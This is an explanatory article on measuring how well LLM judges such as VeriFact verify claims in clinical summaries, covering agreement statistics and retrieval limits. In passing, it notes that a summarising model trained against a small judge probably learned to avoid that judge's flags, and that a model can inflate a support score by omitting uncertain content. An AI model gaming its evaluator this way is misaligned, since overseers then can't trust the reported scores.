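Suppose a judge accepts two claims about a job applicant, rejects a third, and correctly answers that the text is not fully accurate. The claim-level margin is 2/3, but step-verdict alignment is only 1/3 because one of the three steps agrees with the negative verdict. A correct verdict can therefore look inconsistent with the judge's steps when one bad claim is enough to fail a text. This should happen less often when the judge receives one atomic claim at a time, as in VeriFact.

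Qi and colleagues evaluated VERDI with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. On three public datasets, VERDI scored 0.72 to 0.91 with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 0.66 to 0.80 with GPT-5.4-mini. On three factual checks at the job site Indeed, where the researchers work, flagging 17–23% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts caught 71–88% of its errors.

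Much of the model's performance on Indeed's data came from the word counts. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the model scored 0.843 using the counts alone, 0.715 using the three reasoning scores alone, and 0.832 using all seven numbers. The word counts did not carry over well to other kinds of text, so a hospital would need its own labelled verdicts to fit the model. The hospital would also need a judge that writes out its steps, because VeriFact's short reasons contain little for the program to measure.

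VERDI also misses many errors in which the reasoning is consistent but wrong. In 59% of the errors on claims from FEVER, at least 80% of the intermediate conclusions agreed with the verdict. The Ambien verdict would be similarly hard to catch because it agreed with the judge's explanation, which cited a real note.

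## How closely do the verdicts match those of expert readers?

In a January 2025 preprint, Chung and colleagues reported that VeriFact's verdicts matched the clinicians' consensus up to 92.7% of the time, whereas two clinicians agreed with each other at most 88.5% of the time. They suggested that the system therefore checks facts better than the average clinician. But the 92.7% is for sentences and the 88.5% is for atomic claims, and it is easier to agree with a consensus than with an individual clinician.

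### How the clinicians labelled the summaries

The 100 patients were randomly sampled from those in MIMIC-III with at least ten notes, including at least two written by physicians during the last hospital stay. Each patient has two summaries of that stay, one by their own doctor and one by Llama 3.1 70B. To write its summary, the model shortened each note to at most four sentences, then went through the shortened notes in chronological order, updating a single draft.

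The 25 clinicians, who all co-authored the study, each labelled all the propositions for 12 randomly assigned patients, so three clinicians labelled each patient's propositions. Their specialties ranged from anesthesiology to pediatrics, and they had practised for five years on average. They saw one proposition at a time, without the summary it came from, and were not told whether a doctor or a model had written it. They could search a PDF of the patient's notes, from which the researchers had removed the discharge summary.

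The consensus label was the one that at least two of the three clinicians chose. For 478 propositions (3.6%), all three chose different labels. Two more clinicians then labelled these, and if they also disagreed, they settled the label in discussion with a third.

The public data release, which the researchers updated in August 2026 to match the final version in *NEJM AI*, contains 13,070 propositions, compared with 13,290 in the preprint. Chung and colleagues count a proposition repeated within a document only once, which may explain the difference. The preprint used only Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, while the final study compared nine judges with 8 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives the final study's best agreement as 93.2%, and the clinicians' again as 88.5%.

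### Does VeriFact beat clinicians?

The preprint has separate results for each kind of proposition, so a like-for-like comparison is possible. These are the figures for model-written summaries:

| Propositions | Two clinicians | VeriFact and the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

VeriFact matches the clinicians on atomic claims and beats them by 8 points on sentences. On doctor-written summaries, its best results were 64.9% and 66.8%. If the later figure of 93.2% is also for sentences, the comparable figure for clinicians is still 84.7%. VeriFact's figures are slightly inflated because each is the best of 72 configurations, chosen using the same propositions it was scored on.

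The two columns also measure different things. The clinicians' figure is how often one clinician's verdict matches another's, and either can be wrong. VeriFact's figure is how often its verdict matches a majority vote, which removes many individual mistakes.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a label has only two values and that three clinicians are each right 92% of the time, independently of one another. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

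0.92² + 0.08² = 0.853

The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.92³ + 3 × 0.92² × 0.08 = 0.982

A fourth clinician with the same skill matches the majority when both are right or both are wrong:

0.92 × 0.982 + 0.08 × 0.018 = 0.905

So this fourth clinician would score 90.5% against the consensus, and the original three would score only 85.3% against each other, although all four are equally good.

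The same calculation, applied to the clinicians' real agreement rates, estimates how often an equally skilled outsider would match their consensus. Two clinicians agree on 88.5% of atomic claims, so the outsider would match the consensus on at most 92.9%. For sentences, the agreement rate is 84.7% and the limit is 90.0%. These are upper limits because real disagreements tend to cluster on hard propositions. If clinicians disagreed only on propositions that split them evenly, the outsider would match the majority no more often than they would match a single clinician.

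An average clinician should therefore score between 88.5% and 92.9% on atomic claims and between 84.7% and 90.0% on sentences. VeriFact scores 88.8% on atomic claims, near the bottom of the clinician range, and 92.7% on sentences, above the range. This comparison is rough because the real task has three labels, but it suggests that VeriFact is better than the average clinician on sentences and probably no better on atomic claims. The data release includes each clinician's labels, so other researchers could test this directly by comparing each clinician with the other two.

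### What would a rater who always says Supported score?

High agreement is easy to reach when nearly all the labels are the same. If the record supports 95% of the claims in a collection, a program that labels every claim Supported will be right 95% of the time.

Statisticians correct for this by taking out the agreement that they would expect by chance:

(A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the observed agreement and C is the chance agreement. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both use this formula but estimate C differently. For kappa, C is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. For AC1 with two labels, C is 2s(1 − s), where s is the average share of Supported labels.

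Suppose two raters each mark 95 of 100 claims Supported, and their five negative labels fall on different claims. They agree on 90 claims, all marked Supported. For kappa, C is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is −0.05, slightly worse than chance. For AC1, C is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so AC1 is 0.89, close to the maximum of 1.

Chung and colleagues chose AC1 because lopsided labels affect it less, and kappa can seem too low when labels are lopsided. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, four physicians reviewed a fact-checker's verdicts and all agreed in 85% of cases, yet Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was only 0.16. The study attributes the low kappa to the labels, almost all of which were "correct". That explanation is correct but incomplete, because a low kappa can also mean that raters aren't picking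 out the same errors, and a high AC1 can hide this.

The published statistics also give a rough idea of how lopsided the labels in VeriFact-BHC are. On atomic claims from model-written summaries, the clinicians' agreement was 88.5% and their AC1 was 0.88, so C can be at most about 0.08, even allowing for rounding. With three labels, C is half of 1 minus the sum of the squared label shares, so it can be that low only if about 91% or more of the clinicians' labels were Supported.

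A rater who always said Supported would therefore match the consensus on roughly 91% or more of these claims, compared with 88.8% for VeriFact. That rater would have an AC1 of about 0.9 and a kappa of zero. For sentences, VeriFact's two-label results (92.8% agreement and an AC1 of 0.92) imply that between 91% and 98% of labels were Supported, averaged over the system and the consensus. The same rater would probably do about as well as VeriFact on sentences.

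Such a rater would never find an error, so VeriFact is clearly more useful, but the agreement rate can't show how much more. That takes two other numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of supported propositions that the judge marks Supported, and *specificity* is the share of unsupported propositions that it rejects. The always-Supported rater has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. (Some studies treat an error as the positive result, which swaps the two terms.)

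Chung and colleagues calculated both for one of their best configurations. They conclude that it recognises supported propositions well but is poor at distinguishing Not Supported from Not Addressed. It tended to choose Not Supported where clinicians chose Not Addressed, and it never used Not Addressed for a sentence from a model-written summary. Merging these two labels hardly changes the results for model-written summaries, where both are rare.

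### How often do clinicians agree on an error?

A judge's specificity depends on what counts as an error, and the clinicians often disagreed about that. Chung and colleagues found that when at least one of the three clinicians had marked a proposition Not Supported, two clinicians agreed only 31% to 34% of the time, depending on the kind of text and proposition, and AC1 was between 0.00 and 0.09. Where at least one clinician had chosen Not Addressed, agreement was about 31% for model-written summaries and 46% to 51% for doctor-written ones.

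This is partly because the groups, by definition, leave out every proposition that all three clinicians marked Supported. When three raters split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so a group made up entirely of such splits would have an agreement rate of 33%.

The clinicians were rarely unanimous in marking a proposition Not Supported. At least one of them chose that label for 3,402 propositions, including the 478 on which all three chose different labels. For the average to be between 31% and 34%, all three must have chosen Not Supported for only about 4% to 8% of the 3,402.

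Chung and colleagues note that clinicians search the notes in different ways, interpret them differently and have different thresholds for each label. One reader might accept "intubated due to worsening septic shock" because the man was in shock at the time, while another would insist on the reason the nurses recorded. A reader might also miss the relevant note.

Mistakes in the consensus can give a good judge a low score. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are truly unsupported. The consensus correctly rejects 40 of them but also wrongly rejects 19 of the 950 supported claims, an error rate of only 2%. A perfect judge would reject the 50 unsupported claims. Those include only 40 of the 59 claims that the consensus rejects, so the judge's measured specificity would be 68%.

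These labels are also hard for a model to learn. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, trained a medical model with 8 billion parameters on VeriFact-BHC and examined the propositions it flagged as Not Supported by a clear margin. In their tuning data, 29% of the flagged propositions were Not Supported, compared with about 8% of all propositions. Seven in ten flags were therefore false alarms, and the flags caught only 18% of the Not Supported propositions. This model is much smaller than VeriFact's judge and used a keyword search, so VeriFact may well do better.

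### Other comparisons with experts

*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* compares a group of models with individual physicians more fairly. Senior physicians chose three key facts, such as a new diagnosis or a follow-up appointment, from the discharge summary of each of 30 Stanford patients. Two versions of a summarising program called MedAgentBrief, one using GPT-4o and the other DeepSeek-R1, then wrote a new summary for every patient. Seven physicians decided whether each key fact appeared in each summary, and their majority vote became the standard. A jury of ten language models voted on the same question.

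On the summaries written with GPT-4o, the jury's kappa with the physicians' majority was 0.81. The researchers also compared each of the seven physicians with the majority of the other six, and the average kappa was 0.67. Both figures measure agreement with a majority, so neither the jury nor the individual physicians had the advantage that VeriFact had. GPT-4o's summaries included about 65% of the key facts, so always answering "present" would have been right only about 65% of the time, with a kappa of zero.

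The sample is small, with 90 judgments for each version of the program. The jury's lead of 15 points has a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 29. On the DeepSeek-R1 summaries, the jury's kappa was 0.75, only 2 points above a single physician's, and the interval for that difference is −11 to 15. The researchers wanted to show that the jury was at most 10 points worse than a physician. Because the interval includes 11 points worse, the DeepSeek-R1 result is weaker than the reported P value (below 0.001) suggests.

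The jury also has an easier task than VeriFact, because it looks for a given fact in a short summary, whereas VeriFact has to search the patient's notes for evidence for a claim.

Two other medical studies had similar results with panels. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, which covers cancer research papers, agreement between human experts was only 0.36 to 0.43. A panel of five language models reached a kappa of 0.67 with the expert panel when four models had to approve a fact. The researchers chose that threshold after trying several on the same data, so the 0.67 may be slightly too high.

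In *MedProbeBench* (2026), three senior medical experts judged whether the cited reference supported the clinical claim in each of 200 pairs. GPT-4.1 had 87.3% precision, 85.6% recall and a kappa of 0.79 against their majority verdicts. These figures imply that about 36% of the pairs had the label that the study counts as positive, so the labels were much more evenly mixed than in VeriFact-BHC. This makes the result stronger evidence that GPT-4.1 can tell supported claims from unsupported ones. But GPT-4.1 was given the right reference with each claim and didn't have to search for it.

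#### Judging citations at TREC

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) report a much larger comparison in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a yearly series of tests for search systems. The study covered 45 sets of answers to 36 questions from Bing users. Each sentence in an answer could cite passages from the web. GPT-4o and human judges decided whether the first cited passage supported the sentence fully, partially or not at all.

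When the human judges worked from scratch, they chose the same label as GPT-4o for 56% of 6,742 pairs. Based on the label counts, about 34% agreement would be expected by chance, so kappa is roughly 0.33. The main difference was in the use of "no support", which the human judges chose for 35% of the pairs and GPT-4o for 18%.

For 14 of the questions, the judges could see GPT-4o's label before they chose their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The questions were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but seeing the model's answer probably influenced some judges. A hospital that tests a verifier by having clinicians review its verdicts could overestimate its accuracy for the same reason.

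A person who had not taken part in the original labelling then judged 537 of the pairs again. This person's kappa was 0.27 with GPT-4o and only 0.07 with the first human judges. Thakur and colleagues conclude that models can be a reliable alternative to human judges. But 0.27 is low too, so the result may be stronger evidence that the human labels were unreliable than that the model is reliable.

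In one example, a sentence says that Taylor Swift's age was a major factor in a breakup and that her relationships with people her own age, such as Joe Jonas, were easier. The cited passage is about the breakup with Jake Gyllenhaal. The human judge chose full support and GPT-4o chose partial support. GPT-4o's verdict seems right because the quoted passage doesn't mention Jonas.

The two kinds of judge agreed much better on the ranking of systems. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings, was above 0.79, so the judges put about nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. Many errors on single sentences cancel out in an average over all of a system's answers, so a judge that is good enough to compare two summarising programs can still miss the wrong sentence in a patient's summary.

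### Reading a support score

Suppose that a verifier reports that 90% of the claims in a set of summaries are Supported. Some of the other 10% will be correct claims that the judge rejected, and some of the 90% will be errors that it missed. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, it is possible to correct for both. Let s be the reported share of Supported claims, t the true share, a the sensitivity and b the specificity. The judge marks a claim Supported when it accepts a supported claim or misses an unsupported one:

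s = a × t + (1 − b) × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives:

t = (s + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.70, a reported 90% corrects to (0.90 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.92 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.60/0.62, or 96.8%. These values are illustrative, but such a judge would judge about 91% of the claims correctly, close to VeriFact's agreement with clinicians.

Here is the same example with 100 summaries of 31 claims each:

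| | Judge says Supported | Judge flags the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record supports the claim | 2,760 | 240 | 3,000 |
| Record doesn't support it | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 2,790 | 310 | 3,100 |

Of the 310 flagged claims, 70 (22.6%) are real errors, so a clinician who reviewed every flag would reject more than three-quarters of them. But reading the flagged claims would uncover 70 of the 100 errors, whereas reading 310 claims chosen at random would uncover about ten. Among the 2,790 claims that passed, about 1 in 93 is wrong.

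The false alarms outnumber the real errors because there are 30 times as many supported claims to make mistakes on. For the same reason, the correction depends heavily on the sensitivity. This is what a reported 90% would mean at three levels, with the specificity fixed at 0.70:

| Sensitivity | Truly supported | Real errors among flagged claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.92 | 96.8% | 22.6% |
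| 0.95 | 92.3% | 53.8% |

If a hospital measured a sensitivity of 0.92 when the real value was 0.95, it would underestimate the number of errors in its summaries by more than half. Specificity matters less here, since lowering it from 0.70 to 0.50 changes the estimated true share only from 96.8% to 95.2%. The hospital would therefore need clinicians to label a large sample of its own summaries, because sensitivity and specificity can both change with the type of text, the length of the record and the model that writes the summaries.

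The correction is also too imprecise to use on a single summary. The cholangitis summary also scored 90% (27 out of 30), but the standard error of its corrected score would be about 9 points, compared with about 0.9 points for 3,100 independent claims.

If a hospital uses the same judge to compare two summarising programs, the reported difference will be smaller than the real one. With the values above, a real difference of 10 points would appear as 6.2, because the formula multiplies every difference by a + b − 1. The better program should still rank higher if the judge is equally accurate on both.

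That condition can fail when developers use the judge to train the program. Liu, Ni and colleagues had their small judge compare pairs of summaries, then trained a summarising model to prefer the better-supported one in each pair. The share of Not Supported claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% according to that judge, but only from 11.6% to 6.4% according to GPT-4o. The summaries did seem to improve, as two researchers making 100 blind comparisons preferred the trained model for factual accuracy 56 times and the original 18 times. But the model had probably also learned to avoid whatever the small judge tended to flag, so only a separate judge could score it fairly.

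### What the score can't see

A support score also doesn't measure omissions, so a model can raise its score by leaving out anything uncertain. To prevent this, Liu, Ni and colleagues compared summaries only if their claim counts differed by six or fewer, and rewarded each summary for the number of claims it contained.

Omissions may be more common than invented statements. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), clinicians used a tool called CREOLA to check model-written notes of medical consultations. The hallucination rate was 1.47% of sentences in the notes, and the omission rate was 3.45% of sentences in the consultation transcripts. Transcripts are much longer than notes, so omissions outnumbered hallucinations by more than the percentages suggest.

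To find omissions, a verifier has to start with a fact from the record and check whether the summary includes it. A good summary leaves out most of the record, so somebody has to decide which facts matter. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, physicians chose three key facts for each patient. GPT-4o included 48% of these facts when given all the notes in one prompt. MedAgentBrief, which goes through the notes one by one and revises its draft, included 65%. Summaries contradicted a key fact less often than they omitted one, in 10% to 25% of cases depending on the system.

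In one of these contradictions, the summary said that a patient had started apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, when the patient had switched to it from another such drug, fondaparinux. The next doctor would need to know about the first drug and why it was stopped. VeriFact might well accept the summary's version, since the notes record the patient starting apixaban. The jury detected the problem because the switch was the key fact it was checking for.

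The jury checks only three facts per patient, so it can't detect the omission of any others. Choosing the facts also takes a physician's time, though a language model can suggest candidates. A support score and a check for key facts catch different errors, so a hospital would need both.

### Use in hospitals

Hospitals have already used model-written summaries with real patients. Stanford tested MedAgentBrief for ten weeks in 2025 on a 24-bed unit, where 11 physicians received a draft summary for each patient every morning. The program checks its draft for unsupported claims and links statements to the notes they came from.

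According to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, physicians who gave feedback on 100 summaries reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm if uncorrected. It described a patient's move from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the oral drug to prevent a different problem. Independent reviewers later decided that the summary posed no risk. A verifier would probably have passed it, because the notes support the change of drug.

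The physicians estimated that each draft saved them more than ten minutes, but the saving measured from time logs was three minutes at most. They also reported less burnout. The hospital kept the program running after the pilot but switched it off in April 2026, shortly before its records supplier introduced a similar tool. The researchers now plan to build a system for evaluating such commercial tools.

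In a test on 100 admissions, NYU Langone Health had residents revise model-written and physician-written summaries to a common standard. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* reports that the residents edited 31.5% of the model-written text on average and 44.8% of the physician-written text, and presents this as a sign that the model's summaries were better. But Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that the senior physicians who then reviewed the summaries found more inaccuracies in those that had started as AI drafts. The residents may have changed less of the model's text partly because they trusted its fluent writing and overlooked its mistakes, a tendency known as automation bias.

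NYU Langone has since linked every fact in a model-written summary to its source note. The links make statements faster to check, but doctors still have to decide which links to open. A verifier's flags could help them choose, although doctors may start to ignore the flags if most are false alarms. Neither hospital's study tested this, and Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact only on old records, so it isn't yet clear whether its verdicts would help doctors catch more errors.

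## What goes wrong when the support is spread across many notes?

For most of the claims discussed so far, one fact was enough to support the claim. If a physician wrote that the man with cholangitis "has a history of COPD", the search only has to find one copy of that line to support the claim that he does. A *multi-note claim* is one that no single note supports but several notes together do. Splitting the text into atomic claims doesn't get rid of these. "The patient remained afebrile" (had no fever) is atomic because it asserts one thing about one patient, but it can depend on every temperature that the nurses took.

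### What different claims demand

The claim about intubation below comes from the cholangitis summary. The others are fictional.

| Claim | What it demands | Facts needed | Can a fixed top N suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The patient went home on an antibiotic that works against her infection." | Joining two facts | 2 | Yes, if the search finds both |
| "The patient had three admissions for pancreatitis in 2022." | Counting events | 3 for "at least three", all of that year's admissions for "exactly three" | Only for "at least three" |
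| "The patient's creatinine rose steadily." | Describing a trend | Every measurement | Only if N is large enough to hold them all |
| "The patient remained afebrile." | Covering a whole stay | Every reading, but 1 to refute it | Not in general |
| "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock." | Giving a cause | 1 if a note gives the reason, otherwise at least 3 | Only if a note gives the reason |

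Joining facts is hard when one looks unrelated to the claim. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses the invented claim "The founder of Acme was born in France." Checking it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The last passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a search for the claim may well miss it. In the antibiotic example, one note might list bacteria that are sensitive to ciprofloxacin and another might record a prescription for ciprofloxacin, with neither containing the words "works against".

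To count events, the judge has to work out which notes describe the same event, since ten notes may all mention one admission in May. If the notes describe three admissions with different dates, there were at least three. To rule out a fourth, the judge needs some assurance that the search returned every relevant fact, and a list of the 50 most similar facts doesn't provide that.

Two values can show that creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, was higher at the end of a hospital stay than at the start, but checking that it rose "steadily" also requires the values in between. That takes five facts for a five-day stay with one test a day, and 42 for a three-week stay with two tests a day, which almost fills a 50-fact context even without duplicates.

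Temperatures are worse because a nurse who takes one every four hours records 60 in ten days, more than a list of 50 can hold. Doctors often write "afebrile overnight" or "afebrile throughout", which reduces the facts needed to one per day or even one in total, but the verifier then depends on the doctor having checked the readings.

More facts may not help the judge verify a cause. If no note gives the reason, the judge needs evidence of the tube, the shock and the order in which they occurred, and even all three don't establish the reason.

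The error caused by a missing fact also depends on the claim. If a true claim joins two facts and the search finds only one, the judge will probably reject it. The judge will probably accept a false claim that a patient had no fever during a ten-day stay if the search misses the one fever in the record.

### The odds of finding every fact

If a claim needs k facts and the search finds each with probability r, independently of the others, it finds all of them with probability rᵏ. With r = 0.9 and k = 5, this is about 0.59, so a search that misses one fact in ten leaves about four in ten claims that need five facts with incomplete evidence.

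| Chance of finding each fact | 1 fact | 2 facts | 5 facts | 10 facts | 20 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Real misses are not independent. If the five facts use similar words, a query that finds one will probably find the rest. In the extreme case, the search finds all five 90% of the time and none 10% of the time, so the evidence is complete with probability 0.90. The opposite can happen when facts compete for places in the search results. If each fact is still missing 10% of the time but the search never misses more than one at once, the misses add up to 50%, so the evidence is complete only half the time. With the same miss rate for each fact, every other pattern gives a probability between 0.50 and 0.90.

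A fixed N creates this competition. It also sets a hard limit, because a claim that needs 60 separate facts can never have complete evidence in a context of 50 facts.

Duplicates can help or hurt the search. If the record holds three copies of a fact, and the search finds each one independently with probability 0.6, it finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94. But copies have nearly the same wording, so the search tends to find all of them or none. They also take up places in the search results that another of the five facts may need.

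A judge that has all the evidence must still combine it. Pavlíček and colleagues tested this with small collections of passages, where a single search retrieved all the annotated evidence for 226 of 228 claims. Their program, built on a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence supported or refuted. The judge had all the evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 and gave a firm verdict on the other 18, but the program's checking rules overturned those verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch found that a failure to combine information caused 22.7% of their small judge's errors on claims from school mathematics problems. They recommend that benchmarks include more claims that require combining information.

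### What a single vector can return

Dense retrieval has its own limit when a query must retrieve facts that have little in common. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that, for embeddings with a given number of dimensions, some sets of documents can't be the top results for any query.

Take n documents and a search that returns the top k. There are C(n, k) different sets of k documents, and an ideal search would have some query that returns each one. Suppose that for every set, some query scores all its members above every other document by a gap of at least 2γ. If all the vectors have length 1 and contain d numbers, then:

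C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

In the proof, two queries that return different sets, each with a clear gap, must lie at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. The larger ball can hold only a limited number of these balls, and the limit depends on d. If there are more sets than this limit, some set has no query that returns it with the required gap.

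With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, a search over 1,000 documents needs at least 6 numbers per vector to be able to return every possible pair, and 135 to return every possible set of 100. For a billion documents and sets of 1,000, the minimum is 6,177, more than the roughly 4,096 that the largest embedding models provide. For a patient's record, which is much smaller, the minimum is 89 with 1,400 facts and sets of 50. VeriFact's embedding model, BGE-M3, uses 1,024, so the theorem doesn't rule out a good search of one patient's notes.

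These are minimums, and real models do far worse. To show this, Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT out of very simple sentences. Each document lists what one fictional person likes, and each query asks who likes a particular thing, such as "Who likes apples?" Each of the 1,000 queries has two correct documents. These all come from the same 46 people, paired in almost every possible way, and the full version adds 49,954 other people.

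In the full version, leading embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the right documents in their top 100. With only the 46 documents, the best model found fewer than 60% in its top two. The theorem can't explain this second result, because the models use at least 1,024 numbers per vector, and 12 were enough for 46 documents when the researchers adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers. Training a model on similar examples barely helped. Weller and colleagues suspect other weaknesses in how these models work.

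BM25 scored almost perfectly because the queries and documents use the same words. When the researchers replaced the words in the documents with synonyms, its score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for one of the embedding models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read the 46 documents and all 1,000 queries together, answered every query correctly.

LIMIT is probably a harder test than a search of atomic facts. One vector has to represent each LIMIT document, which lists dozens of unrelated likes, whereas an atomic fact asserts only one thing. LIMIT is a better model of searching stored passages that cover several subjects. A verifier also needs less than the theorem requires, because the five facts behind a claim only have to be among the fifty it retrieves.

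### Claims that need a whole book

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced NoCha, short for "a novel challenge", an early test of widely spread support. Readers wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels, most of them published in 2023 or 2024. Each pair has a true claim and a similar false one. A model gets credit only if it labels both correctly, so guessing scores 25%.

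One true claim is that a character called Emily Sparrow was pregnant with John's child. The early chapters leave two possible fathers. Emily's baby grows up and has a daughter, Annie, and near the end of the book John tells Annie that he is her grandfather. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the whole book but rejected the claim because the text never names the father outright.

Annotators examined 121 of the pairs and judged that 12.4% depended on one or two sentences, 39.7% on a longer passage and 47.9% on the whole book. The researchers also tested GPT-4o with excerpts of about 285 words, which they found with BM25. These are the shares of pairs that it labelled correctly:

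| Where the evidence is | 5 excerpts | 25 excerpts | 50 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 46.7% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| One longer passage | 22.9% | 43.8% | 45.8% |
| Across the whole book | 25.9% | 29.3% | 41.4% |

With five excerpts, GPT-4o did no better than guessing on pairs that needed the whole book. With fifty, it did better, but still scored about 32 points lower on them than on the sentence-level pairs. The groups are small (15, 48 and 58 pairs), so the differences are approximate.

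Across all 1,001 pairs, GPT-4o with five excerpts recognised 90.0% of the false claims but accepted only 33.7% of the true ones. With 50 excerpts, it accepted more of the true claims (65.7%) but recognised fewer of the false ones (79.6%). This trade-off is visible in NoCha because half of its claims are false by design, while VeriFact's agreement rates could give only indirect evidence of it.

The best score in 2024 for a model reading whole books was GPT-4o's 55.8%. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview later reached 67.4%. Human readers agreed with 97.4% of the labels in a sample of single claims. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o and o1-preview, so these scores are mainly useful for showing how the difficulty grows as the evidence spreads out.

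### Questions about long patient records

The most detailed evidence from hospitals is BRIE, a benchmark by the group that built TRACE, the program for removing copied text. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues designed it to imitate a doctor who is admitting a patient and needs to know the patient's history (*A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, 2026). Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted dated facts from all the notes written before the admission and removed duplicates. It then wrote questions relevant to the admission and answered them using only those facts.

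Two physicians reviewed each question, and a third settled disagreements about its relevance. The final set has 508 questions about 68 Stanford patients, who had a median of 400 notes each. For 200 questions, only one of the two physicians accepted the answer without objection. The median answer contains five facts, and the longest contains 21. Of the questions, 276 concern a single event, and 232 require the model to combine information from several places in the record.

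The researchers tested nine language models and five ways of supplying the record. They measured fact recall, the share of facts in the reference answer that also appear in the model's answer. The second column below shows how much lower average recall was on multi-note questions than on single-note ones. The last column shows the drop when the oldest fact needed was more than 180,000 tokens back in the record.

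| What the model received | Multi-note drop | Old-fact drop |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent notes, up to the model's limit | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Most recent notes, up to 180,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 50 passages from a BM25 search | 0.14 | Not significant |
| 50 passages from a dense search | 0.13 | Not significant |
| Notes that the model searched for as an agent | 0.20 | Not significant |

The study's main text gives overall recall as 0.28 to 0.78, but its full results table gives 0.43 to 0.80. Either way, the best system left out at least a fifth of the facts. In a sample of answers, 99.2% of the facts agreed with the record, so the models rarely invented anything.

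Dense search finds a ten-year-old passage as easily as one from yesterday, but retrieval didn't solve the problem of support spread across many notes. Models did worse on multi-note questions with dense or BM25 search, and the drop was only 0.01 to 0.02 smaller when they simply read the recent notes. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from choosing and combining facts. The 0.20 figure for agents isn't directly comparable because only two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5, worked as agents.

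One question was about earlier rashes and their treatment in a patient who had received a stem-cell transplant. Three leading models, given the recent notes, left out that two drugs had helped. They also missed that the chronic rash depended on the dose of ponatinib, a leukaemia drug. If no note states this link, a checker would need at least four facts to support it: two different doses and the state of the rash at each.

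Dense search had higher recall than BM25 with all nine models, the reverse of the result on LIMIT. Clinical questions and notes often use different words for the same thing, which probably matters more here than the limits of a single vector. The researchers also tried a search that stores one vector per token. This design did much better than single vectors on LIMIT, but here it didn't improve on the other methods.

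With Claude Opus 4.7, dense search had about the same recall as reading the recent notes (0.80 versus 0.79) and cost far less. At Anthropic's prices, filling the model's million-token window costs about $5 per question, while 50 retrieved passages cost about $0.25. Many records are too short to fill the window, which reduces the saving. Cahoon and colleagues estimate it at $837, or 86%, over the whole benchmark.

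Some of the omissions may reflect how the researchers scored the answers. For 87 of 100 sampled questions, physicians accepted at least one other interpretation with its own answer. Scoring each response against whichever answer matched it best raised recall by 0.12. This correction is generous because taking the best of several scores raises the average even when they differ only by chance.

The program can also write new questions, which guards against models having seen the old ones in training. Cahoon and colleagues ran it on 100 patients admitted in 2026 and produced 1,000 questions without physician review. Qwen 3.5 27B had an average recall of 0.70 on these, compared with 0.73 on the original set. Questions that drew on multiple notes were again harder.

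### From answering to checking

BRIE tests how well models answer questions, not how well they verify claims, so its recall figures can't be converted into error rates for verdicts. Verification is easier in some ways. The claim "The rash improved with clotrimazole" includes the drug's name, which helps the search find the right note, while a question about earlier rashes wouldn't include it. The model in BRIE also has to choose which facts to include in its answer, so some of its omissions are matters of judgment. A verifier doesn't have to make that choice.

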